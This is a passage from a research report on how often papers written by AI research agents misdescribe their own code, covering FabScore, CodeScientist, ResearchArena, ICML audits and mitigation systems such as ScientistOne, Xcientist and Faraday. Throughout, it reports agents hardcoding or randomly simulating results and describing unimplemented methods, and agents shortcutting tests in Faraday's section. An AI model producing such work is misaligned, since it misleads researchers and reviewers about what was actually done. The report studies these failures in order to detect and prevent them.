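FabScore extracted 6,978 results from the 144 papers. It verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrication accounted for 1,174 results, or 16.8% of the total.

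The 90 papers from research systems came in equal numbers from FARS, the first version of The AI Scientist, and MLR-Agent. MLR-Agent is a simpler system that Hui Chen and Bryan Hooi, two of FabScore's developers, had helped to build. The percentages in all but the last column are shares of reported results:

| Source | Papers | Results | Verified | Not checkable | Experiment fabrication | Any fabrication | Papers with any fabrication |
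|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

The last column gives the share of papers with any of the three kinds of fabrication, not just misdescribed methods, and one wrong number is enough to fail a paper. For FARS, the 10.0% consists of three papers with five wrong values in total. No FARS paper had a procedure that conflicted with its code, but with only 30 papers, the true rate of such conflicts could still be nearly 10%.

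Papers with more results have more chances to fail. The accepted conference papers contain about 90 results each, compared with 18 for MLR-Agent, so MLR-Agent's 50.0% is worse than it looks next to the conference papers' 59.3%.

The rates for individual results are based on 6,978 results that are far from independent, because one faulty script can make a whole table wrong. Of The AI Scientist's 30 papers, 17 contain no errors, whereas nearly every paper would contain several if the errors were spread evenly. The 27 rejected submissions contain more than half of all the experiment fabrications, so the overall rate of 16.8% would change a lot with a different mix of papers.

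Chen and colleagues think FARS did best because it uses newer models and a more elaborate division of labour. They credit The AI Scientist's moderate rate to its fixed datasets and starting programs, which MLR-Agent lacked. These explanations are plausible, but the systems differ in too many ways to test them. The groups also worked on different topics, and a small experiment that finishes in an hour is easier to carry out correctly and to verify.

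### What went wrong in the experiments

Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,174 experiment fabrications by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Simulated or hardcoded values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% |
| A formula or metric gives wrong values | 24.0% |
| The order or logic of the program differs from the paper | 18.8% |
| A model or dataset named in the paper is unavailable | 3.8% |
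| A bug makes the program run incorrectly | 3.5% |

Submission 220 belongs in the first row. The developers think this happens because agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement, which fits the implementation drift in Lossfunk's project. But they inferred this from finished code, and most of these files, unlike Lossfunk's logs, don't record what the agent tried first.

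Wrong formulas and bugs are harder to classify as paper-code gaps, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych's definition excludes bugs. Removing both categories would lower the rate of experiment fabrication from 16.8% to about 12% of results. Removing both is probably too strict, because some wrong formulas change what an experiment measures.

### Accepted and rejected submissions

FabScore found at least one fabrication in 22 of the 27 rejected papers and 16 of the 27 accepted ones. This is weak evidence that reviewers preferred papers without fabrications, because a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in seven if acceptance had nothing to do with fabrication.

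The gap looks much wider when counted by individual result, at 11.7% against 53.6%. Much of the gap is because FabScore could not check 68.5% of the results in accepted papers. Among the results it could check, the rates were about 37% and 64%. The unchecked results might be better or worse than the rest, so these figures are only a rough comparison.

FabScore also covers only papers with available code. It includes all 27 such papers among the 48 accepted, so the 59.3% does not cover the other 21. The 27 rejected papers are a sample from about 200.

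### What the AI reviewers caught

The conference's three AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge to check whether any AI review had raised a concern about each of the 1,027 fabricated results in the 38 affected submissions. The reviews raised concerns about 13.8% of the results overall: 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, 32.5% of the wrong values and 51.9% of the mock data cases.

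The 10.2% figure may be too high, since a reviewer got credit for any concern about the result, even if it had missed the actual fault. The developers also looked at the 49 reviews that had covered at least one fabrication. In 63.3% of these, the main complaint was a contradiction within the paper, and only two reviews mentioned a mismatch between the text and the code.

The difference makes sense given the reviewers' job. They scored soundness, significance, clarity and originality, and Bianchi and colleagues report that the reviewers could be good at finding contradictions in a manuscript. One reviewer noticed that the text gave a statistic as 0.0148 while a table gave it as 0.005. If a paper consistently describes a procedure that is missing from its code, the manuscript contains no such contradiction to find.

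The comparison also leaves out the conference's own code audits, in which Claude Code found the random numbers in the catalyst paper and the mock checkers in submission 325 before FabScore existed. The AI reviewers missed most of these mismatches, but the conference had a tool that could find them.

### Few false alarms, many misses

To test FabScore, six people with experience of AI research examined its findings on 30 papers. Two experts judged each finding separately and then agreed on a verdict. They compared two versions of the tool, one using Claude Code and the other using OpenAI's Codex:

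| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Correct type, among those confirmed | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because false accusations are harmful. The experts could see the tool's verdict and explanation while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, but 98.6% agreement is still a good result.

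The experts did not search the papers for fabrications that the tool had missed, so the study does not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the tool finds. If the two agents divided the papers into results in the same way, the two columns imply at least 270 genuine fabrications in the 30 papers. Claude Code found 142 of them, so its recall would be at most 53%. The true fabrication rate across all 144 papers could be well above 21.2%, though the sample is too small to say by how much.

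In 18 of its 25 disagreements with the experts, Claude Code classified the problem as a wrong value when the fault was in the procedure. This suggests that experiment fabrication makes up an even larger share than in the published figures.

### Results are not methods

FabScore evaluates individual reported results, so its percentages are hard to translate into statements about methods. The 30 papers in the human evaluation include *DualScale Diffusion*, which has a faulty upscaling layer but reports its scores accurately. An agent that traces the numbers could verify them all, while one that notices the layer could mark every score of the new method as fabricated, so one faulty component can count as zero fabrications or as dozens.

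The agent can also miss wrong settings. It does not extract hyperparameters as claims, so a paper that misstates its dropout rate fails only if the agent connects the discrepancy to a particular result. In the invented λ = 0 example, rerunning the code would reproduce 81.7%, so the agent would have to notice while reading that the launch command never sets λ.

Missing code creates a larger blind spot. Under FabScore's instructions, the agent can report fabrication only if it finds code or output that contradicts the paper. If the implementation is merely absent, the result counts as unverifiable. The rule is fair, since authors may have forgotten to upload a file, but it also lets them avoid a fabrication verdict by supplying less code. Submission 291, which the conference audit rated critical for having no code, would probably have no fabricated results under FabScore's rules.

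FabScore therefore undercounts pure omissions. It can still catch one if the code produces a score for the "full method" without including the promised component, because the code then contradicts the paper. If the repository contains neither the component nor an experiment that claims to use it, the agent has nothing to compare with the paper. This matters most for the accepted conference papers, where more than two thirds of the results were unverifiable.

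### Whether "fabrication" is a fair word

In research ethics, fabrication normally means making up data or results and reporting them as real, which excludes honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues define it as a discrepancy between the paper and what the code does or produces, regardless of intent. But FabScore's instructions describe hardcoded results as "obvious and deliberate malfeasance", and an agent cannot establish intent by reading a line of code.

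The strong word is defensible. If a script draws a success rate at random and the paper presents it as a measurement, the result is made up, whatever the author or agent meant to do. A milder term such as "inconsistency" would make the problem in submission 220 sound as minor as a misprinted table.

"Fabrication" is too harsh a word for many other cases. If a graduate student used the wrong formula for a metric or introduced a bug, most people would call it an error. The conference papers also have human co-authors, and a charge of fabrication can damage their reputations even if an agent wrote the faulty script without their knowledge. The word fits best where simulated values replace an experiment or mock data replace real data. Those two causes cover about 590 results, or 8% of the 6,978 that FabScore examined. "Mismatch" would be a better name for most of the other cases, unless there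 is evidence of how they arose.

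## How common the gap is, and how it compares with human-written papers

Published rates of mismatch in AI-written papers range from zero to 90%. In 30 papers from FARS, FabScore found no procedure that conflicted with the code. Two researchers who read 39 papers by another agent, Kimi Code, found a wrong setting or a missing component in 35 of them. The range reflects real differences between the systems as well as differences in how the papers were checked.

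Language models did most of the counting in Google's audit and in FabScore. In two other projects, people read the code themselves.

### CodeScientist: one expert and 19 papers

CodeScientist is a research system from the Allen Institute for AI that mostly studies language-model agents in text games and other simulated worlds. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the system produced about 2,000 ideas and an expert chose 50 of them. The system tried to carry out each chosen idea five times, and 41% of the 250 attempts ran to completion. The system flagged the results for 19 of the 50 ideas as interesting enough for people to inspect.

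Three outside researchers read the 19 papers, and a majority approved 13 of them as sound and at least slightly new. One of the developers then read the code and logs, reran the experiments with larger samples, and rejected seven of the 13.

Seven out of 13 overstates the rate of gaps between papers and code, because only one of the seven had code that failed to do what the paper described. In three others, the effect vanished in the larger sample. The remaining three relied on a model, benchmark or baseline that was too simple.

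That paper is about an agent that builds a graph of facts about its surroundings and verifies the graph before using it. The agent supposedly outperforms a baseline that skips the verification. In the code, neither agent ever uses its graph, and both pick their actions at random, so any difference between their scores was due to chance. Two of the three outside reviewers had considered the paper sound, and all three had considered it new.

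The expert found a second case among the papers that the outside reviewers had rejected. That paper compares simulated worlds generated from templates with worlds made by hand, but its program contains hardcoded versions of both, so the result was predetermined.

That makes two papers out of 19, or 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 33%. The expert may also have missed some cases. Jansen and colleagues warn that the program often contains much of the claimed mechanism and that the fault may be in only one or a few lines, and their programs averaged about 500 lines. The 19 papers also aren't a typical sample, because the system picked them for their results.

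CodeScientist's writing step received the plan, code, results and logs, but the graph paper still described something that never happened. The AI Scientist's unused temperature scaling is a similar case, since the writer there also had access to the code.

### ResearchArena: 117 papers checked by hand

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and 13 computer science topics in a setup called ResearchArena. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and output files.

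They recorded a "setting mismatch" if the paper claimed a component that the code lacked, or if a hyperparameter in the text differed from the one in the configuration. They recorded a "results mismatch" if the reported numbers did not match the output. The article's headline rates of 5% for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code cover only the papers with both kinds. Zhang and colleagues give the full counts on their project website:

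| Agent | Setting mismatch only | Results mismatch only | Both | Any setting mismatch | No mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 34 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10 | 6 | 12 | 22 of 39 (56%) | 11 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 5 | 4 | 30 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 0 |

Of the 117 papers, 60 (51%) had a setting mismatch. The counts do not separate missing components from wrong hyperparameters, so a paper that misstates its learning rate counts the same as one whose code lacks the main component. The share of papers with a missing component could be much lower than 51%.

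Some cases are serious. A Kimi Code paper on adapting image classifiers to new conditions reports scores that the program drew at random around hardcoded values, much like submission 220 at Agents4Science. The Kimi Code paper also reports two analyses that have no code. A Claude Code paper on compilers claims to use 87 benchmark programs, but its files support only 20.

Codex's low rate may be partly due to the kind of paper it writes. Only 13% of its papers propose a method, compared with 46% for Claude Code and 79% for Kimi Code, and there is less to misdescribe in a paper without a new method. Three agents are too few to separate the effect of the kind of paper from that of the agent's quality. Even so, Codex's 8% is not comparable with Google's figures, because every paper in that audit presents an algorithm.

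A project can also change its plan without producing a false paper, as some of Codex's did. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of its 39 projects departed from the plan or the manuscript, for example by leaving out a planned baseline. Only three of Codex's papers had a setting mismatch, so at least five of those eight projects' papers described their components and settings accurately.

### Discrepancies in human-written papers

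The best collection of cases from human-written papers is SciCoQA, the source of this report's definition of a discrepancy. To build it, Baumgärtner and Gurevych gathered 10,636 issues (notes that users post on a code repository) from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 candidates, and people kept 59. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also used 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these, and people kept 65.

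After a final check, 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers remained, 42 from issues and 50 from reproduction reports. The other 543 discrepancies in the collection are synthetic. GPT-5 made them by altering the code of 204 papers so that it no longer matched the text.

One of the real cases is the extra function call described at the start of this report. It occurs in a conditioning layer, which lets an outside input adjust the signals inside a network. The paper gives the adjustment as

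new signal = σ × signal + μ

where the network calculates σ and μ from the outside input. The code first squeezes both into the range between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. Suppose σ is 2, μ is −1 and the signal is 3. The paper's formula gives 5. In the code, σ becomes 0.88 and μ becomes 0.27, so the result is 2.91. Someone who reimplemented the layer from the paper would get a network that behaves quite differently.

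The best models found fewer than half of the 92 real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70% of the synthetic ones, but it had created them itself.

Discrepancies in human-written papers seem to differ in kind from those in AI-written papers. In 55% of the 92 human cases, the code does something differently from the paper. In most of the rest, the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions. The published percentages imply that only about 12 of the 92 involve a component missing from the code, whereas missing or broken components made up about half of the findings in Google's audit. The comparison is rough, because users who file complaints don't look for the same things as an LLM judge.

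SciCoQA can't give a rate for human-written papers, because a repository without a complaint may have had no careful readers. The reproduction reports give a better estimate, since each team worked through a paper in detail. At most 50 of the 171 reports (29%) yielded a discrepancy that passed the checks. The true rate is probably higher, because the teams were trying to reproduce results, not list every difference.

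Closer reading turns up many more discrepancies. For 20 papers in the collection, Baumgärtner and Gurevych combined the known discrepancies with those that three language models had found and people had confirmed. After removing minor ones, they had 129, or more than six per paper. These papers were already under suspicion, so six is too high an estimate for an ordinary paper. But no single model found more than 56% of the 129, which suggests that some discrepancies remain undetected.

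Many of these differences have innocent causes. Different people may write the paper and the code, or the authors may simplify a formula for readability or improve the program after publication. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) reports 20 cases in which a paper's results did not match those from its published files. In nine of them, the authors had released different code or data from what they had used. Some repositories in SciCoQA are reimplementations by people other than the paper's authors.

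### An audit of 36 conference papers

A more representative sample comes from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) started with the 742 papers that ICML 2026 selected as spotlights. They found 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical, drew 50 of these at random, and dropped 14 because of missing files, computing needs or restricted models.

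Coding agents then compared the remaining 36 papers with their code by static analysis. They recorded 238 contradictions, in which the paper states one thing explicitly and the code does another. The largest categories were:

| Category | Contradictions | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 41 | 26 |
| Training objective | 41 | 22 |
| Data | 40 | 20 |
| Network architecture | 33 | 18 |
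| Evaluation procedure | 30 | 20 |

One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released scripts use 0.001. Another describes a training objective that measures the distance between a prediction and its target, but its code squares that distance. Squaring makes the correction grow with the error, so the worst predictions dominate training, whereas a plain distance corrects large and small errors with equal force.

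The agents rated 73 of the contradictions as highly severe, and 25 of the 36 papers had at least one of these. No human validated the contradictions or the ratings, and Wang and colleagues say the counts are not error rates.

The agents listed another 44 cases separately because the code for something in the paper was absent. With a human-written paper, code can be absent because it was not released. For example, one team released a new optimizer, the part of a program that adjusts a network during training, but not the code for training and testing a language model with it, so the experiment may well have taken place as described. STAR's mechanisms, by contrast, were missing from the program that produced its score.

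Some of the 238 contradictions will be false alarms. Liu and colleagues, who built the discrepancy detector Dude, attribute false alarms mainly to reading too much into vague descriptions and to reporting trivial code, such as setup steps that no paper would describe.

Dude reduces the first kind of error by having one agent go back to the paper for more exact wording before another agent repeats the comparison. Wang and colleagues similarly had their agents extract the paper's requirement independently of the code and report a contradiction only when they had an explicit statement. In tests by Liu and colleagues, simpler detectors had a precision of 74% to 92%. If the same range applied to the contradictions that Wang and colleagues reported, between 176 and 219 of them would be genuine, or five to six per paper.

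*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) found that authors can often clear up a suspected problem. At STAI-X 2026, authors first filled in a checklist stating what their code could reproduce. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures from the 36 accepted papers, and human reviewers approved 20 issues in ten papers. The issues included missing implementations and conflicts between paper and code, but also programs that crashed. The authors responded with explanations, new files or corrected code, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues.

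The same audit shows that a failed run is weak evidence of a problem. The agent judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, since a check can fail because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still showed a need for clarification or repair.

### Why the counts cannot be averaged

| Source | What it counts | Who judged | Which papers | What it leaves out |
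|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-written** | | | | |
| Meng and colleagues | Papers: 25 of 45 (56%) | LLM judge; people checked a sample | All papers by three systems on five tasks | Simplified details |
| Nam and colleagues | Papers: 11 of 49 (22%), before repair | Language model | One system, on problems from conference papers | Simplified details |
| Chen and colleagues | Reported results: 1,174 of 6,978 (16.8%) | Coding agent; experts checked 30 papers | 90 papers by three systems and 54 conference submissions | Results with no code to check |
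| Jansen and colleagues | Papers: 2 of 19 (11%) | One expert | Those the system flagged as interesting | Ideas the system did not flag |
| Zhang and colleagues | Papers: 60 of 117 (51%) | Two researchers together | All papers by three agents | Mismatches in results alone |
| **Human-written** | | | | |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Discrepancies: 92 in 72 papers | People, with language models | Papers that drew a complaint or a reproduction attempt | Bugs and adjustable hyperparameters |
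| Wang and colleagues | Contradictions: 238 in 36 papers | Coding agents | Random sample of ICML spotlights with code | Absent implementations |
| Dong and colleagues | Issues: 20 in 10 of 36 papers | Agent, then human reviewers | All accepted papers at one conference | Limits the authors had declared |

An average of these figures would be meaningless, because the same fault can go uncounted in one row and count as a failed paper in another. For example, the invented paper claims λ = 0.1, but its code ran with λ = 0. Google's judge would probably pass it, since the code contains the penalty. FabScore could record one false result, if its agent noticed the launch command. Zhang and colleagues would record a paper with a setting mismatch, and Wang and colleagues would record one contradiction about a hyperparameter. Jansen and colleagues would look at the paper only if the system had flagged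 it.

The rates reported by Wang and colleagues and by Google's auditors don't show whether human or AI-written papers are worse, because the two groups used different standards. Wang and colleagues found a highly severe contradiction in 25 of 36 human papers (69%), but a wrong learning rate can be enough to count as one. Google's auditors failed 25 of 45 AI-written papers (56%) under a rule meant to fail a paper only if its code implements a different algorithm from the one it describes. Nobody has published the share of human papers that would fail Google's rule.

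How each group chose its papers also biases the figures in different directions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych started from complaints, which raises the number of discrepancies per paper. ICML's spotlights are among the conference's better papers, which may lower that number. The AI-written papers in Google's audit and ResearchArena include the systems' worst work because nobody discarded the failures.

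### No matched comparison so far

Human-written papers also describe algorithms that their code does not implement. To find out whether AI-written papers do so more often, researchers would need to apply the same check to human and AI papers on similar topics, with similar amounts of code. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The team collected 300 papers, of which 52 were AI-generated and most of the others came from conferences and journals. Annotators labelled claims from all of them as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Agreement was fairly good on 500 claims that two people labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

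But FactReview was a test of reviewing software, and its main results pool all 300 papers. The claims cover novelty, proofs and experimental design as well as whether the code implements the method. Yue and colleagues favoured papers that had drawn many concerns from reviewers, and they did not match the AI-generated papers with human ones on the same subjects. A breakdown of their labels by source would be interesting, but it could not settle how common the gap is in AI-generated papers compared with human-written ones.

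ResearchArena also includes human papers, but only their text. An automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for typical human submissions to ICLR. The reviewer never saw any code, so these scores don't measure how often papers in either group misdescribe their methods.

A better test may already be possible. ScientistTwo worked on problems from recent conference papers, so each of its papers has a human-written counterpart. Where the original authors released their code, the same judge could check each paper against its code, ideally without being told which paper humans wrote.

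Even then, the judge might not be equally good at finding discrepancies in human and AI-written papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most leading models did worst on the newest papers, probably because they had seen the older ones in training. When given only the code, the models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with the paper. Such memory would help a judge find faults in well-known human papers but not in new AI-written ones. However, many human repositories are longer, which would make their discrepancies harder to find.

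AI-written and human-written papers are also becoming harder to separate. Researchers now often use coding agents for part of their work, and Wang and colleagues disclose that they used AI to draft text and write analysis scripts. Papers from before about 2023 would make a cleaner human baseline, but models are most likely to have memorized those papers.

Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable guess is that human-written papers contain many small discrepancies, and that the code for AI-written papers more often replaces or omits the main method. Human researchers usually know which program they ran, and other people often build on their code. An AI research system may produce a paper that nobody compares with its code. This guess is based on how the work is done, not on measurements.

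### Papers without code or logs

All these counts exclude papers whose code is unavailable. Only 241 of ICML's 742 spotlight papers were eligible for the ReproBridge sample, although some of the others were purely theoretical. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which compares 44 bioinformatics projects with their papers, notes that projects with inaccessible code can't be checked and that inconsistencies may be more common than its sample suggests.

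Code alone may not be enough to confirm a gap either, because a checker also needs a record of what ran. Most of the AI research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed don't release one. In tests such as ResearchArena, the researchers have this record because they keep the agent's whole workspace. Human authors release only what they choose to, which makes gaps between their papers and their code harder to confirm.

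Nobody knows whether papers without code are worse than papers with it. Authors may withhold code because it doesn't match the paper, or because it contains private data or belongs to their employer. Leaving these papers out can change a rate substantially. Agents4Science accepted 48 papers, and FabScore found at least one fabricated result in 16 of the 27 that had code. The rate for all 48 could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if none of the other 21 has a fabricated result, to 77%, if they all do.

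## How research systems try to keep the paper true to the code

Letting the writing agent read the code isn't enough to keep the paper accurate, as The AI Scientist's unused temperature scaling showed. Some developers have since built checks into the writing process, and one team has tried to train an agent to keep to the method. Others want journals and conferences to inspect the code after submission.

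### ScientistOne: a source for every claim

Google's ScientistOne has the most elaborate writing process. In the company's own audit, 14 of 15 ScientistOne papers matched their code. Meng and colleagues built the system around a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable through recorded evidence to a source. For a claim about the method, the source must be the implementation.

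The system writes a paper in six steps:

1. **Conceive.** A language model reads the literature brief, the experiment log, the scores, the solver's code and the abstracts of key papers. It writes an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag naming its source: a line in the log, a score, a citation or an ablation result.
2. **Ground.** An ordinary program checks the tags. Every source must exist, the reported score must match that of the best run, and a baseline score without a source must carry the label "estimated".
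3. **Critic.** A language model looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons.
4. **Resolve.** A language model rewrites the outline and drops or softens unsupported claims. Steps 2 to 4 run at most twice, and the system abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
5. **Compose.** The system turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time.
6. **Verify.** A program called the Claim Verifier checks the finished text against the tagged sources. A language model then rewrites or removes the sentences that failed, and deletes all the tags.

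In a hypothetical example, a paper on copying data between clouds claims, "The solver adds a penalty to reused links." The model first puts this claim in the outline and tags it `experimental_log.md:212`, where the coding agent had noted "added penalty to reused links, cost now 640". The grounding program confirms that line 212 exists. The critic finds nothing wrong, so the claim stays in the rewrite and becomes a sentence in the method section. The Claim Verifier then compares the wording of that sentence with the log around line 212 and passes the claim because the two share most of their words.

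If the tag had pointed to a line about something else, the verifier would have flagged the sentence for rewriting or removal. If the writer had marked the claim as unsourced, the system would have dropped it. These checks should prevent many of the made-up claims found in other systems' papers. AutoResearchClaw's "36 LLM prompting strategies", for instance, would have needed a supporting line in the log.

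### The log is not the code

In ScientistOne, the model that writes the outline reads the solver's code, but no later check compares a method claim with that code. The tags can't point to a line of code either. The checks therefore do not meet the system's own standard for method claims.

The log is a good source for numbers because it records the evaluator's output, but its account of the method is only another description by the agent that wrote the code. If a bug gave every part of the data the same route, as in AI-Researcher's paper on this task, a paper claiming that the solver penalizes reused links would still match the log, and both would be wrong. Lossfunk's coding agent wrote in its log that removing the tree search had preserved the project's core idea, and a paper that repeated this would also match the log.

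Shared wording is also a crude test of whether two statements mean the same thing. "Removed penalty on reused links" shares most of its words with the claim it contradicts, while an accurate paraphrase of that claim may share very few.

Meng and colleagues measured how well the tags work for numbers, but there is no such measurement for method claims. The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from the 15 papers, and 627 matched their sources. Most of the other 12 were the verifier's mistakes, such as reading the subscript *k* − 1 as the number −1, and at most four were real errors. However, the test allows a difference of 5%, so in the invented λ = 0 example, a score of 81.7 would pass even if its tag pointed to the baseline's 81.2.

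ScientistOne's only misaligned paper, on Cloudcast, claimed an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", although its code is a fixed routing heuristic. The phrase does fit how ScientistOne searches for solutions. A language model proposes approaches for five parallel branches, an evaluator scores them, and the system derives new branches from the best two and repeats the cycle. If the log described this process, the verifier would have found matching words there. This explanation is a guess, like the similar one for DeepScientist's "27 generations", because Meng and colleagues don't trace the error to a line in the log.

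The auditors credit the verifier's "method-code cross-check" with catching nearly all such errors. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the verifier they describe checks method claims against the log, and they don't report how many errors it caught.

They also never ran the system with the verifier switched off, so the first step, in which the model reads the code, may have contributed as much to the 14 matching papers as all the later checks. AI-Researcher had 12 matching papers without any comparable procedure. A fair test would compare papers written with and without the verifier, using a judge who didn't know which were which. With separate papers in each set, reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 93% would take about 100 papers per set. ScientistTwo's perfect score after correcting its text against the code can't replace such a test.

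The procedure has drawbacks besides the extra calls to a language model. If the coding agent didn't log a step that the code performs, the writer has no source for it and may have to leave it out, so the paper would omit a real component instead of describing an invented one. The verifier also misses vague exaggeration such as "near-optimal". The system deletes the tags, so readers of the finished paper can't follow them.

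### Finding a component in the code does not show that it ran

A tag could point to the code instead of the log. In the simplest version, a program would check whether every function and parameter named in the paper exists in the source. This check is quick, needs no language model, and could have exposed that STAR's cost estimate was missing from the code.

But many components exist in the code and have no effect. The AI Scientist's temperature scaling, the penalty in the λ = 0 example and the upscaling layer in *DualScale Diffusion* would all pass a check for existence.

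A more informative check is to switch the component off and rerun the program with the same seed. If the result is identical to the last digit, the component almost certainly had no effect. The λ = 0 program would fail this test.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Xcientist, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that divides each idea into components and gives each one a role and a proposed test. A "validation contract" lists the required implementation, baseline and outputs, and a separate agent inspects the work before the project moves on. The developers point out that being able to switch a component off only makes it possible to compare results with and without it, and the system still has to run that comparison.

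One of its projects was meant to improve the traffic forecasts of an existing network, Graph WaveNet, by adding a correction to them. The first program instead replaced Graph WaveNet and did worse. A paper that described this program as the planned addition would have reported that the correction makes forecasts worse, although nobody had tested the correction. Later versions restored the network. The system then removed a filter from the correction, which changed the average error by only 0.0019. The final model used a different component in place of the filter and improved on Graph WaveNet by 0.032.

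Wang and colleagues compared Xcientist's records with those of three other systems on three research tasks. For each claim about an implementation, an audit asked whether the records confirmed that the design described was the one that ran. The totals for the three tasks are:

| System | Claims | Confirmed | Contradicted | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 122 | 114 | 1 | 7 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 43 | 12 | 2 | 29 |
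| EvoScientist | 33 | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 38 | 5 | 0 | 33 |

The developers' main measure, "claim drift", is the sum of the last two columns. Its rates across the three tasks are 4% to 9% for Xcientist and 38% to 100% for the other systems. But the audit confirmed only one mismatch in 122 claims for Xcientist and two in 114 for the other systems combined, so nearly all of the difference in claim drift is in how well the systems kept records.

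Good records are still worth having. The audit also covered claims about earlier research and about results. Across all three kinds, it left 172 of the other systems' claims unresolved. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence and found that 113 of these were sound and 34 were wrong. Human reviewers checked 20 selected verdicts and changed six, all to "supported", so the automatic audit may be too strict.

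These results come from the developers' own audit, which penalized missing records and so favored a system designed to keep them. The audit also judged each system on its own claims, which differed in number and content. The developers did not test which part of Xcientist accounted for its results. Xcientist's own comparisons take extra runs, and it didn't complete them all. In a project on memory for chatbots, some components had no matching test, so nobody can say which of them produced the improvement.

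### Faraday: training an agent to build what the paper describes

The company Inherent tried to improve the agent's habits instead. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to reproduce figures from published papers. Faraday is given a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour to run an experiment that yields the figure, using a seventh of a graphics processor. It is a fairly small language model that directs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

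Faraday works from an existing description of a method, and the code has to match it. Implementation drift starts when an agent writes code from a description, so an agent that drifted less would leave fewer mismatches for later checks to find.

After each attempt, an LLM judge inspects the code and the record of the run, and gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
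- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

Training rewards the average score, so implementation directly accounts for only a fifth of the reward. An agent that hardcoded the right curve would lose marks for implementation and probably for cheating, but it could still score well on resemblance.

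Faraday showed the habit the developers wanted when it had to train a small network to produce a regular pulse. Training failed at first, and Codex started to build the network by hand instead. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. In a task based on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring, Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills that solved the test problems, while Faraday ran the learning phase. The developers picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads.

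According to the AI judge, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine learning tasks used in its training. On 68 unseen tasks from other sciences, it beat both on 60%. For the training tasks, Falck and colleagues also give scores for each criterion. Faraday led on the scope of its experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the figure, but was only about level with Claude on implementation. Training seems to have made Faraday more thorough than Claude, but not more faithful to the method.

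Evidence from human experts is limited. Eleven experts made 41 rankings of the three agents' attempts and put Faraday first in 29. The developers had chosen tasks on which the AI judge gave Faraday a clear lead, and they acknowledge that the result can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. In another study, they chose tasks on which two AI judges disagreed. The correlation between the experts' rankings and those of Faraday's judge was only 0.19, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation among the experts themselves was also low, at 0.30.

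Instructions alone could not replace training. The team put Codex's prompt through 24 rounds of automatic improvement, and the final version named specific faults to avoid, but the scores barely changed. Training takes a lot of computation, however. Faraday needed about 53,000 attempts (80 per step for 659 steps), each with a limit of 30 or 60 minutes. An agent trained this way may also learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work. The developers hid the scoring guide from Faraday to make this harder.

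### Requiring code and logs

Journals and conferences can decide what authors must submit, though they can't control how a system writes its papers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) argue in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that anyone submitting an AI-generated paper should also have to submit the code and the complete logs.

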